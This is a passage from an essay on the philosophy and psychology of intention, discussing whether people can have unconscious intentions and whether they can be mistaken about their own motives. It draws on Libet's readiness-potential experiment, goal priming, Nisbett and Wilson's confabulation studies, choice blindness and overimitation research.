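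Bayne replies that guiding a movement isn't enough. The sight of a cup or a doorknob triggers the anarchic hand, whatever the patient believes or intends. He contrasts this with someone who has resolved to avoid sugar but reaches for a doughnut at an office party. That person would keep his hands in his pockets if he learned that the doughnut was poisoned, or that he would get a million dollars for resisting it. As far as Bayne knows, learning either of these things would not affect an anarchic hand, and the patient would have to sit on the hand to stop it.

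From this he argues more generally that there are no unconscious volitions. He holds that a volition belongs to the person as a whole, not just to some part of her brain. Any state that belongs to the person must be able to contribute directly to what he calls central coordinating agency, which means roughly that it can interact with her judgements, intentions and desires. He claims that only conscious states can do this.

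Bayne's argument depends mostly on the claim that only conscious states can make contact with a person's beliefs and plans. He supports it mainly by comparison with perception. Information that a person takes in unconsciously can speed up or slow down her thinking, he says, but she has to become conscious of it before it can inform what she believes and plans. He suggests that the same is true of volitions. But perception and action may differ in this respect. If a person could draw on what she knows about her situation in pursuing an unconscious goal, that goal would be in contact with her beliefs, and Bayne's claim would be false. Psychologists who study goal priming say they have found such goals.

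Bayne also considers people who act without paying attention, such as someone pacing while lost in thought. He argues that they are still faintly aware, in the background, of what they are doing, and that they would stop at once if they saw a snake in the corner. Experts also remain aware of what they are doing, but they think about larger units of it, whereas a novice has to think about where to put her foot. Even a lorry driver who remembers nothing of the last hour may have been aware of driving at the time.

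On this view, the cook is dimly aware of seasoning the stew. It is hard to see how an experiment could show whether she is, because asking her would draw her attention to the spoon in her hand, and if we wait until later, she may have forgotten. Mele and Bayne may disagree less than they seem to, since Mele needs to claim only that the cook isn't thinking about her intention.

Bayne also describes a father who normally drops his son at kindergarten on the way to work. One day the kindergarten is closed and he has to take the boy with him. He is preoccupied and leaves the boy asleep in the back of the car in midsummer, and the boy dies. The father still intended to look after his son, but his intention didn't produce the thoughts it should have when he parked. For Bayne, cases like this suggest that an intention needs consciousness to be effective.

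The case shows that an intention can fail to guide someone when nothing brings it to mind, but it doesn't show that intentions always have to come to mind. The woman with the books is aware each evening that she is putting two more in her bag. Bayne counts that as a conscious volition, and it could come from an intention to leave that she isn't aware of. His argument allows this because it doesn't require her to be conscious of why she is taking the books.

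### Are conscious decisions ever intentions?

Peter Carruthers thinks that when someone says to herself "I'll do it", these conscious words are never the intention. An intention is supposed to settle what to do, but on his account the words only prompt further unconscious processing, which determines whether to treat them as a decision. The intention forms after that, and the agent has to infer that she has it.

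In an example from Vierkant that seems to fit, someone tells herself to get up now, then turns over for another five minutes. She apparently hadn't decided to get up, though it sounded as if she had. But people can settle a question and then change their minds or give in to temptation. She may have decided to get up and then failed to keep to her decision, like the gambler who decides to stay at home and ends up at the casino.

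Mele rejects Carruthers's account and says that conscious intentions clearly sometimes lead directly to movement. Vierkant points out that Mele gives no positive argument for this. He adds that Carruthers can give up some details of his account as long as some unconscious deliberation always comes between the words and the action. But unconscious processing after a decision need not be deliberation about whether to act. When Maria decides to crack an egg, her brain still has to work out how to move her fingers, but nobody would say that she hasn't decided yet. Carruthers would have to show that *whether* to crack it is still undecided, and the sleeper who stays in bed is too unusual a case to show this about decisions in general.

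If Carruthers is nonetheless right, all intentions are unconscious, so unconscious intentions aren't exceptions that need special evidence. People would differ only in how well they guess what their intentions are.

### Libet's experiment

In the 1980s the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet seemed to detect people's intentions to move before they were aware of them. He asked people to make a simple movement, such as flexing a wrist, whenever they felt like it within about 20 seconds. They also had to note when they first became aware of their decision, urge or intention to move, three terms Libet treated as interchangeable. Meanwhile, he recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

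Earlier researchers had found that a slow build-up of electrical activity, called the readiness potential, precedes spontaneous movements. Bayne gives the main figures:

| Event | Time before the movement |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | about 550 milliseconds |
| Participant reports first being aware of the decision or urge | about 200 milliseconds |

The brain signal therefore began about 350 milliseconds before the participants said they were aware of anything. If the signal is an intention, or what Bayne calls a volition, it existed for about a third of a second without their knowing. The philosopher David Rosenthal draws this conclusion. On his theory, a mental state is conscious only when the person is suitably aware of being in it, so the same volition can begin unconsciously and become conscious a moment later.

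Mele agrees that intentions to act now don't have to be conscious, but he doubts that Libet recorded one. The signal is too faint to pick out on a single attempt, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before. This method leaves out every occasion on which the same activity built up but no movement followed. If there are many such occasions, the signal is more likely to reflect an urge, which a person can have without acting on it. Mele also relies on the idea that an intention settles what to do, whereas an urge to flex one's wrist does not.

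Aaron Schurger and his colleagues offer a more radical explanation, in which the signal may not correspond to any mental state. Brain activity constantly rises and falls. If someone has agreed to move at no particular moment, a chance rise may push it over the threshold at which movement begins. When researchers average the recordings backwards from the movement, they are bound to find a gradual rise, because they have selected moments when the activity was already rising. Similarly, if someone measured the waves in a harbour and averaged only the seconds before water came over the wall, the average would rise smoothly even though nothing had been building up in the sea.

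Bayne finds this convincing. If Schurger is right, the readiness potential is not evidence of an unconscious intention and may not even help cause the movement.

The participants had agreed to flex their wrists, so they had known since the start of the session that they would. Even on Rosenthal's interpretation, they were unaware only that the moment had come, and only for a third of a second. That is very different from not knowing for several months that one is settled on leaving a job.

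### Goal priming

Goal-priming experiments study whole patterns of behaviour, so they are closer to the cases that interested Freud. In a typical experiment, some participants do a word puzzle containing words connected with a goal, such as "win" and "succeed", while others do one with neutral words. Everyone then does a seemingly unrelated task, and the experimenters compare how the two groups behave.

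Schlosser and Lumer describe a range of priming results. People who had read words about rudeness, kindness or helping were more likely to be rude, polite or helpful in the next task. People primed with achievement tried harder to do well. When researchers primed the goal of forming an impression of someone, participants who had only been asked to read a list of character traits began to work out what a person with those traits would be like. In the most famous example, people walked more slowly after reading words they associated with the elderly.

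The last of these needn't involve a goal, because the idea of old age might be linked directly with moving slowly. Psychologists such as Custers and Aarts (2010) think that helping and rudeness are different, because they take a different form in each situation. No single movement counts as being rude, so a fixed link between a word and a movement couldn't produce the behaviour. It seems instead that the word activates a representation of the goal, and that what the person knows about the situation then determines how she pursues it. If this happens without consciousness, then an unconscious state is interacting with her beliefs in the way Bayne says it can't.

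The philosopher Neil Levy thinks instead that the words only change how people do what they were already doing. In one experiment, participants already had the conscious goal of doing a task, and the words affected their accuracy by changing how fast they worked. Bargh and colleagues (2001) suggested that the experimenters had added an unconscious goal to the conscious one. Both descriptions fit that result. Schlosser thinks Levy's interpretation is much less plausible for experiments in which researchers made people more cooperative or helpful by showing them words too briefly to notice.

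It is also uncertain how far we can trust the findings. Schlosser acknowledges that several attempts to repeat some of the most influential experiments either failed or produced much smaller effects. He still considers it unlikely that there is no real effect, because so many other studies support the findings. But researchers publish their failures less readily than their successes, so a count of published studies can make a weak effect look well established.

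Even if the effects are real, we still have to ask what the participants were unaware of. Researchers usually ask participants afterwards what they noticed and whether they saw any connection between the tasks. Someone who says no may have been unaware of the words, if they appeared only for an instant, or aware of the words but not of their influence. Neither possibility shows that she was unaware of her goal. For example, a participant might read several words about kindness in a puzzle and then help a stranger pick up some papers. She knows that she is helping, and may well intend to, but she doesn't know that the puzzle made her more likely to help.

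To find a goal that people don't know they have, experimenters would need to ask them, as they act, what they are trying to do, and then show that their behaviour keeps adjusting to bring about some other outcome. The achievement studies come closer to this than the helping studies, since a person may not notice that she is trying harder than usual. But the experiments compare groups, so if the primed group does slightly better on average, perhaps only some of its members had an extra goal, and the results don't show which ones.

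It would take still more to show that someone has an unconscious intention. According to Schlosser, psychologists define a goal either as a mental representation of a state that the person desires, which is something like a desire, or as a representation of something that the person is committed to approaching or avoiding, which is closer to an intention. The experiments fit either definition. They typically end within the hour, so they can't show whether participants would turn down other plans, or keep to the goal when something more attractive came along. At best, the studies provide some evidence that a goal can guide a person's behaviour without her noticing its source, and perhaps without her noticing the goal itself. They don't establish whether any participant was committed to pursuing the goal.

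### Schlosser's derivative intentions

Many psychologists divide mental processes into two systems. System 1 is automatic and produces most of what people do from moment to moment. System 2 is slow and effortful, and operates when a task is difficult or unfamiliar. Schlosser cites an estimate that people consciously control only about five per cent of their behaviour. If only the actions that System 2 produces were intentional, people would do hardly anything intentionally. Schlosser rejects this conclusion, but he also denies that every action guided by a goal is intentional.

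He asks us to imagine someone who meets a member of a group he has a stereotype about. In one version, he notices that the stereotype has come to mind, thinks about how to respond, and then acts. In another, he notices the stereotype and an impulse to be rude, and goes along with the impulse without deliberating. In both versions he forms a conscious intention, so he acts intentionally. In a third version, the stereotype comes to mind and activates the goal of being rude, and he is rude without being aware that this is his goal.

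Schlosser thinks that whether the man is rude intentionally in this last version depends on how he came to respond this way. The cook who seasons her stew absent-mindedly has done it many times, sometimes with a conscious intention. Schlosser calls her present action derivatively intentional because it inherits its purpose from those occasions. A habit picked up in another way, such as by imitation, also qualifies if the person later formed a conscious intention to act that way. In either case, she must still be able to bring the intention to mind. If the man has often been rude to members of the group on purpose, his automatic rudeness may be intentional too. But if he merely absorbed the association between the group and rudeness from the society around him, Schlosser is inclined to say that he isn't rude intentionally, although a goal guides his behaviour.

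This proposal explains why the cook and the man seem so different, even if the same kind of automatic process operates in both. It also fits the way people assign blame. Someone who has practised being rude has less of an excuse than someone who doesn't realise what he has picked up.

But Paul's umbrella habit has the right history too, if he used to carry the umbrella deliberately to stay dry. He can also easily bring that intention to mind, yet staying dry no longer guides what he does. Schlosser can avoid this counterexample by requiring that the goal still guide the action, but then an observer can't rely on Paul's past alone and has to find out how he behaves now.

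People also do new things automatically. Lumer mentions someone who unconsciously takes an opportunity to open a window. She might be absorbed in conversation in a stuffy room she has never visited, and work out the window's unfamiliar catch with one hand while she goes on talking. She would have no habit of opening this window. Schlosser's best reply is probably that she has a general habit of opening windows when she is too warm. But if we describe habits so broadly, almost any sensible action will have a suitable history.

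Both the cook and the woman at the window could say what they were doing if someone interrupted them. This ability may matter more than the habit's history. On Schlosser's own account, even long conscious practice would not make a habitual action intentional if the agent could no longer bring the intention to mind.

Schlosser thinks that whether to call an automatically activated goal an intention is partly a matter of terminology. But he also thinks that such goals really do differ from conscious intentions, because brain-imaging research suggests that the two depend on different regions of the brain. We could keep "intention" for states that people have consciously formed, or say that there are two kinds of intention.

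But on the planning theory, an agent might be settled on something without having consciously decided on it. The woman with the books has never left a job before, so she has no habit of leaving, and she has never consciously decided to leave this one. If she nevertheless treats her departure as fixed, Bratman's theory gives us some reason to say that she intends to go. But if a friend asks whether she means to leave, and she thinks about it honestly and still answers no, Schlosser would have to say that she isn't leaving intentionally.

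## Can an agent be mistaken about its own motive?

The woman with the books may not know that she intends to leave her job. The reviewer whose envy leads him to write a harsh report on a colleague's draft knows what he intends, but thinks he is doing it to improve the draft.

Such a man is easy to invent, but it is harder to show that a real person is like him, because an observer would have to know what moved the person better than he does. Psychologists have mostly avoided this problem by varying something in a situation. If the variation affects what people do, it is among the causes of their behaviour, and the experimenters can see whether anyone mentions it when asked to explain that behaviour.

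### Four pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe several experiments of this kind. In one, they posed as market researchers and asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

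In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose on average from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

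Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging as he walked past. Typically within 45 seconds, participants tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Many said the idea had just come to them, and a psychology professor described picturing monkeys swinging from trees.

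After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of participants mentioned Maier's hint, the swinging cord. But he had first shown some participants a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them said it had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had. So even those who correctly mentioned the swinging cord may have been guessing.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by applying general theories about what causes what. If someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may only have reasoned that people usually enjoy parties for that reason, and checked that no one he strongly disliked was there. Such explanations are often correct, but a stranger could have given them by applying the same theories.

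Nisbett tested this idea with Nancy Bellows. Women read a file about a job applicant and rated her. Versions of the file differed in several ways, such as whether they described her as attractive or mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then said how each of five factors had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such factors would affect them. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

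| What the readers judged | Readers' explanations and the true effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Her intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| How much they liked her | −.31 | .89 |
| Her sympathy for clients | .14 | .84 |
| Her flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers explained their judgements of intelligence very well and their other judgements very badly. In both cases, the outsiders' guesses were close to the readers' explanations. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that we should credit people with awareness of what influenced them only if they explain it better than an outsider does.

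This standard seems too strict. Maria can know that she is baking out of gratitude even though anyone who had heard about the drive to hospital would guess the same. The correlations also compare group averages for only five factors, so they can't rule out that some individual readers knew what had influenced them. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) likewise objects to treating the similarity between participants and outsiders as evidence that the participants lack such access.

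### Causes, reasons and good guesses

The shoppers failed to mention something that influenced them, but it isn't obvious that they were wrong about their motives. Presumably nobody wants a pair of stockings because it is on the right. The position is more like the bakery smell that made Maria think of a cake. She could fail to notice the smell without being wrong about her reasons. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article, makes the related complaint that sceptics who cite the stocking study expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when they should ask whether it reveals the process itself.

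In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Hubacher Haerle argues that the sceptics rely on a "myth of the one true motive". An action can have several causes, and one may work through another. A pair of stockings might look nicer to a shopper because it is on the right, and she might choose it because it looks nicer. If so, she is telling the truth when she gives its looks as her reason, though her explanation, like every explanation, is incomplete.

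The same reply works less well for another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and was warm in one version but cold and distrustful in the other. Those who saw the cold version said that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less. In fact these were essentially the same in both versions, and the students found them irritating because they disliked him. Their explanation left out the main cause, his coldness, and mentioned only something that followed from it, even if their irritation at his accent then added to their dislike.

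Hubacher Haerle considers the view that people know their motive only if they can identify a *relevant* cause of their action. He isn't convinced, since he thinks it can be valuable to know even a minor cause. But suppose the reviewer's wish to improve the draft was a minor cause of his writing the report. He would be right that the wish was among his motives, but it would be a poor explanation of why he was so harsh.

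His envy might make the draft's faults look worse to him, so that he is writing to correct them. He would then be right about his reason and ignorant only of what made it seem so strong. Or it might make him want to hurt his colleague and use the faults as an excuse. To tell the difference, we could ask what he would do if he learned that a harsh report would help his colleague, perhaps by persuading the editor to allow another year for revisions. He would still send it if he only wanted to correct the faults, but he would be much less inclined to if he wanted to hurt his colleague.

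The stocking study contains nothing like the second possibility. It reveals a hidden cause, but not a hidden end that the shoppers were pursuing.

Some of the participants' answers may also have been polite guesses. Nisbett and Wilson admit that the shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in some studies the reasons people gave may have mattered more than the factor the experimenters varied. Adair and Spinner argue that the results are undermined by demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that suggest to participants how to respond. A shopper may give a stranger a sensible answer about why she chose a pair of stockings without having formed a firm belief about her motive.

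### Defending the wrong face

An experiment that compares groups can't usually show which individuals gave a false explanation. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

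The analysis covered 354 switched trials, after excluding two people who saw how the trick worked. Participants detected only 46 of these switches (13%) at the time. Including every switch that people later claimed in interviews to have noticed brought the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% thought they would have spotted such a switch.

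Most then explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. For example, a man who had picked a blonde woman might say he liked her dark hair. A few seemed to describe the original face, for example by praising a smile when the person in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Hall, Johansson and colleagues call this method choice blindness and present it as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006).

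But the participants' first mistake was about which face they had chosen. A man who believes he chose the photograph in his hand will naturally look there for his reason. The reviewer isn't mistaken about what he did. So the experiment doesn't show that people who remember their choices correctly are usually wrong about their motives.

Hubacher Haerle objects that the experimenters had to deceive people, and that nobody swaps our choices in ordinary life. This is a good reason not to infer from the experiment how often people make such mistakes. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most participants would have caught the switches if they had been told to look for them. But the participants came up with their own explanations for choices they hadn't made, and these sounded just like the ones they gave for real choices. A confident, detailed explanation is therefore weak evidence that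 a person has remembered his reasons rather than made them up.

People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect movement. People apparently use both what they wanted and how they moved to judge whether an outcome is the one they chose.

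### Joe goes for a Coke

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions* (Peters 2014) describes one of them, Joe. When Gazzaniga flashed the word "walk" to Joe's right hemisphere, Joe got up and left the testing van. Asked why, he promptly and sincerely said that he wanted to get a Coke from the house. The usual explanation is that speech depends mainly on the left hemisphere, which had received no information about the instruction.

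Joe seems to be wrong about more than the shoppers were. He got up because of an instruction, and he named a purpose that had nothing to do with it. But his answer could have become true afterward, since he may have gone to the house to get a Coke once he had said he wanted one. If someone had handed him a Coke at the door and he had gone back to his seat, that would suggest he was by then walking to get a drink, even though this wasn't why he had stood up.

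### Do people interpret themselves?

Peter Carruthers thinks everyone is more like Joe than they realise. On his view, people learn of their own intentions, judgements and decisions much as they learn of other people's, by rapidly and unconsciously interpreting evidence. They have more evidence about themselves because they can also draw on their feelings, mental images and inner speech, which they know about without interpretation.

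Carruthers argues that this explains why people make up intentions without noticing. It is also simpler to suppose that people use the same ability to understand themselves and others. He cites experiments in which people seem to misread themselves. In one, people who nodded while listening to an unpersuasive message were more likely to think they agreed with it. In another, people wrote an essay about a claim they disagreed with and then unexpectedly received some money. Their stated opinion of the claim shifted, apparently because they took their good mood to be about the claim.

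His account also suggests why people might be worse at knowing their motives than their intentions. By Thursday, Maria has told herself that she will bake, mentioned it to a friend and bought the flour. She may never have put into words why she is doing it. If she can learn of both only by interpreting herself, she has much less evidence about her motive than about her intention.

The main reply in Peters's review of Carruthers relies on two disorders. Patients with an anarchic hand, who came up in Bayne's argument about volition, say they don't intend what the hand is doing. Patients with utilization behaviour use whatever objects are in front of them. One might start brushing his teeth in a doctor's office because somebody has put a toothbrush there. But these patients see nothing odd in this and don't regard it as unintended.

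If people know their intentions only by interpretation, Carruthers has to explain this difference. He might say that the ability to interpret is intact in the first disorder and damaged in the second, and there is some evidence for this. But one patient had both disorders at once. He was troubled by his anarchic left hand but not by the similar behaviour of his right. Peters argues that a single ability can't be both intact and damaged, so people must have some other way of knowing what they intend.

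This is a real difficulty for Carruthers, but it rests on one unusual patient. His ability to interpret himself might have been intact but based on misleading information about his right hand. Peters thinks this is less plausible, given the evidence of damage in other patients with utilization behaviour, but accepts that an explanation of this kind may be possible.

Peters also questions an experiment that Carruthers cites, in which researchers used magnetic pulses to influence which index finger people lifted. Carruthers writes that the participants claimed to have decided to lift that finger. According to Peters, the researchers never reported such a claim, only that most participants were unaware that the pulses had affected their responses. In another study, weak electrical stimulation of a brain area involved in movement made patients feel an urge to move, and stronger stimulation made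 them move. The participants in the finger experiment might similarly have felt a real urge and reported it correctly.

An urge to lift a finger is very different from a reason for writing a harsh report. Even if Peters is right that people sometimes experience their intentions directly, they might still have to work out their motives by interpretation.

### McClelland's two kinds of motive

The American psychologist David McClelland studied lasting motives, such as the desire to achieve things or have power over others. He distinguished the motives people attribute to themselves, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires, from implicit motives, which they look for in the stories people make up about pictures. A man might say on a questionnaire that he doesn't care about winning, then write one story after another about people trying to outdo their rivals.

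The mismatch wouldn't by itself prove the man wrong. His stories might show what excites him, his answers might show what he thinks is worth pursuing, and both could affect what he does. Hubacher Haerle thinks his argument against a single true motive applies to McClelland's studies too. We would need evidence about a particular race to show that the man was mistaken about why he entered it, for example that he withdrew when he heard that his rival wasn't running.

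### Ladner's condition

The reviewer's envy might only cause what he does, or it might be part of what he is doing intentionally. In *Unconscious motives and intentional action*, Ladner proposes a way to decide this for motives that a person can't easily bring to mind. Such a motive contributes to the intentionality of an action it helps to cause if the agent would believe it was her reason, were she self-aware and honest about it.

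He illustrates this with partly imaginary versions of John Wilkes Booth, the actor who assassinated Abraham Lincoln. In one, Booth unconsciously associates Lincoln with his father, whom he resents. If he discovered this, he wouldn't think it had given him any reason to kill the president, so it is no part of what makes the killing intentional. In another, he unconsciously wants to become more famous than his father and brother, both successful actors. If he faced this wish honestly, he would see that it was one of his reasons for killing Lincoln in a theatre, even if he was ashamed of it.

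The condition fits these cases, but it is hard to use as evidence. Maier's participants readily accepted a useless hint as the source of their idea, and a persuasive friend might similarly get the reviewer to "recognise" envy he never felt. Ladner would rightly reply that the motive must also have been a cause, but then we need some other way to find out whether it was.

Having a reason is also different from acting on it. Larry wanted a cream soda, but he went to the barber for a haircut. In another of Ladner's examples, Brutus believes he must kill Caesar to save the Roman Republic, and he also unconsciously envies Caesar's popularity. Ladner says that if Brutus faced his envy, he would see that it gave him a reason to want Caesar dead. But perhaps his envy only made Caesar look more dangerous than he was. An honest Brutus should then say that he acted to save the Republic and that envy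 had clouded his judgement. So the agent must recognise the motive as the reason she acted on, not just a reason she had.

Ladner also thinks that a hidden motive can make up for weak conscious reasons. In his final version of the story, Booth has deceived himself completely, and his only real motive is the wish for fame. Ladner says that Booth would seem almost like a sleepwalker if we judged him by his conscious reasons alone. This comparison goes too far, because Booth knows whom he is killing and has planned where and how to do it. Although he is wrong about what he hopes to gain, he is carrying out a plan, and a sleepwalker isn't.

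### Why build a birdhouse?

One of Ladner's examples provides a simple test of his condition. A man says he is building a birdhouse because he loves birds and wants to feed and watch them. He also has an unconscious wish to get away from his wife and children, and he wouldn't be building it without that wish. When he notices that nobody is bothering him, he considers this a welcome side effect. Ladner stipulates that if the man were self-aware and honest, he would recognise the wish as his reason.

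Without the stipulation, we would have to see what the man did when his two aims called for different actions. Suppose his children offer to help, which would get the birdhouse finished sooner but give him company all afternoon. If he is mainly interested in the birds, he will probably accept. If he leaves the birdhouse for later and goes to clear the gutters, where the children can't follow him, his wish for peace seems to be directing what he does. Ladner's condition would then give the right result, because an honest answer to "Why were you building it?" would have to mention that wish.

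He intends to build a birdhouse and knows it, even though he is mistaken about why. The law relies on a similar distinction between intention and motive. As Hubacher Haerle points out, whether someone intended to kill can decide between murder and manslaughter, but a good motive doesn't make an illegal act legal.

The man may still be wrong about the intention *with which* he is building. If he is doing it to be left alone, then "so that I can watch the birds" is at best part of his reason. His real purpose may also affect how he carries out his intention to build a birdhouse. If he wants to watch birds, he has reason to finish in time for spring and put the birdhouse near a window, but if he wants peace and quiet, he can spend all summer working on it at the far end of the garden.

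Not every mistake about a motive has this effect. If Maria thinks she is baking out of gratitude but is doing it out of friendship, as Tom is, she may have exactly the intentions she thinks she has. But if she is really hoping to borrow the van, as Ines is, she has an aim she doesn't know about. She might begin to suspect this if she heard on Friday that the van was gone and found that she no longer felt like baking.

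## Can an intention be copied without knowing its purpose?

The man who builds a birdhouse to get away from his family doesn't know one of his own purposes, while the baker's apprentice, who copies her teacher by leaving the dough overnight, doesn't know one of her teacher's.

Whether a baking student has copied her teacher's intention depends on what we count as part of it. Both intend to leave the dough until morning. But suppose he does it for the flavour and she does it to do the job properly. Then the intention *with which* she leaves the dough is different from his. If he switched to a recipe that needed no rest, he would bake the same evening, while she would keep leaving the dough overnight until somebody told her to stop.

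### Movements, goals and steps

A girl watches her uncle open a stiff jar by tapping the lid on the table and then twisting it. She might copy his movements, tapping and twisting a jar that is already open. She might copy his goal, and open her own jar by running the lid under hot water. Or she might adopt one step of his plan, and tap the lid because tapping seems to be part of opening jars, without knowing what it does.

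If she copies only her uncle's movements, she intends to tap and twist, and it doesn't matter to her whether a jar opens. If she copies his goal, she intends to open the jar and can choose her own way of doing it. If she adopts his tapping as a step, she intends both to open the jar and to tap it for whatever reason he had, trusting that he had one.

In *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) separated movements from results using a tube that could be opened by breaking it in the middle or taking the caps off the ends. Some children and chimpanzees saw the actions without the tube opening, some saw only the open tube, some saw both, and some saw neither. The chimpanzees mainly reproduced the result, whereas the children often reproduced the actions. But a child who copies an action on trust looks just like one who copies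 it for its own sake, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Useless steps

In Horner and Whiten (2005), *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, a demonstrator used a tool to get a reward out of a puzzle box while young chimpanzees or three- and four-year-old children watched. Some of the actions helped and some did nothing. When the box was opaque, the observers couldn't tell which actions helped, and the chimpanzees copied them all. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless actions. The children copied every action in both cases.

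Psychologists call this copying of actions that serve no purpose overimitation. *The direct perception hypothesis* (Froese and Leavens, 2014) mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times. Adults copy useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans Best Explained as the Result of an Evolved Conformist Bias?* (McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook, 2012). Researchers have found no sign of overimitation in other apes, as *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* notes.

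People might do this only to please an experimenter. To test this, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. As a visitor approached, a member of the team posing as another visitor took a reward out of the box, using both useful and useless actions. Nobody asked the real visitors to copy, and they didn't know they were in an experiment. Most children and most adults still copied every useless action. This is good evidence that overimitation also happens outside the laboratory, although according to *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, psychologists have hardly studied how children do it in daily life.

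In *The role of context in "overimitation"*, March, Rigby Dames and colleagues discuss three common explanations of overimitation and propose a fourth. Each explanation implies that the child has a different intention when she taps a box before opening it.

| Why she taps the box | What she intends | What should make her leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks tapping helps to open it | To tap as a means of opening it | Finding that it opens without tapping |
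| She thinks people ought to tap it | To open it the proper way | Learning that there is no such rule |
| She wants to get on with the demonstrator | To do what he did | No longer caring what he thinks |
| She thinks tapping was one of his goals | To tap the box as well as open it | Wanting only the toy inside |

March and colleagues describe an experiment by Nielsen and others in which four-year-olds watched someone perform useless actions before opening a box. The children copied these actions more often when the demonstrator invited them to play than when a third person just wanted a toy out of the box. So at least some of them seem to have known that the toy would come out without these actions. But other studies have found that children are less likely to copy a useless action if it doesn't touch the box, which makes more sense if they think touching the box might help open it. Probably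 no single explanation covers every child, and two children who copy the same action may intend different things.

### When moving seems to be the point

The fourth explanation comes from research on how adults interpret movements. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed people a cartoon character who jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again, and slid to the other side. For 26 participants, the picture also contained coloured balls and boxes, so that the character seemed to be sorting the balls, and all 26 said this was his intention. Another 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them said he intended to move in that way. A typical answer was "to jump and roll around".

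The participants also saw Tim's next move and said whether they had expected it. This helps test whether the answers above were just descriptions from people who had no idea what he was doing. Of the 43 who thought moving was his only goal, 36 gave answers that fitted the left-right pattern continuing. Of the 26 who had seen the same empty scene but thought he was after something else, such as an object out of view, only 15 did so. In a second experiment, a machine pushed Tim along the same path while he was asleep, and none of the 30 people who saw this said he intended to move that way.

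Schachner and Carey explain the results with an idea from probability theory. Suppose a computer prints either only even numbers or only powers of two, and it prints 16 and 64. Both hypotheses fit, but powers of two is the better guess, because it would be a coincidence if a computer that could print any even number printed only powers of two. "He just wanted to move like that" is like the even-number hypothesis because it fits every possible movement, so people should accept it only when no more specific goal explains what they see. In a third experiment, Tim held a star near a box with a star on it. When he jumped towards the box, nobody said jumping was his goal. When he jumped towards it and away again, between 10 and 13 people in each group of 30 said it was.

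March and colleagues tested whether a visible goal affects what children copy. Children aged two to five watched an experimenter hop coins across a table, either into a box or to an unmarked spot, and then had a turn. They copied the hopping, and similar odd ways of moving, more often when the coins went to an unmarked spot, scoring an average of 1.53 out of 2, compared with 0.87 when there was a visible goal. In a second experiment, all the coins ended up in the box but went first either to plates of matching colours or to blank places on the table. The children again copied the hopping more faithfully when the detour had no obvious point.

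The plates may have distracted the children. A third experiment kept the objects the same and varied only whether the coins went straight to the box or took a pointless detour. The difference shrank to 1.52 against 1.18 and was only just statistically reliable, so distraction may explain part of the effect. The researchers also didn't ask the children what they thought the experimenter was trying to do, so the results are only indirect evidence that children copy a movement because they take it to be the goal.

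If people do reason this way, they will sometimes be wrong. It is sensible to conclude that a dancer is moving for the sake of moving. But when a baker folds dough in a particular way for a purpose that a beginner can't see, the beginner may think the folding is just a flourish. That false belief would be worse than having no belief about the purpose, because the beginner wouldn't think there was anything to ask.

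### Ritual

In some cases a copier may be right not to look for a purpose behind the act. The anthropologists James Laidlaw and Caroline Humphrey, in their essay *Action*, describe a Jain woman in a temple in India who lifts a small oil lamp towards a statue. Anywhere else, we would have to know her intention to know what she was doing. She might be throwing light on the statue, offering it the lamp, or throwing light on herself. In the temple, she can only be performing the lamp-worship, one of the acts that make up the rite.

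They contrast this with a policeman who calls out to a skater that the ice is thin. His words are a warning because he means them as one. If he had only wanted to start a conversation, he would have been doing something else. The woman's private thoughts don't affect which act she is performing, because rules that existed before she came to the temple determine that.

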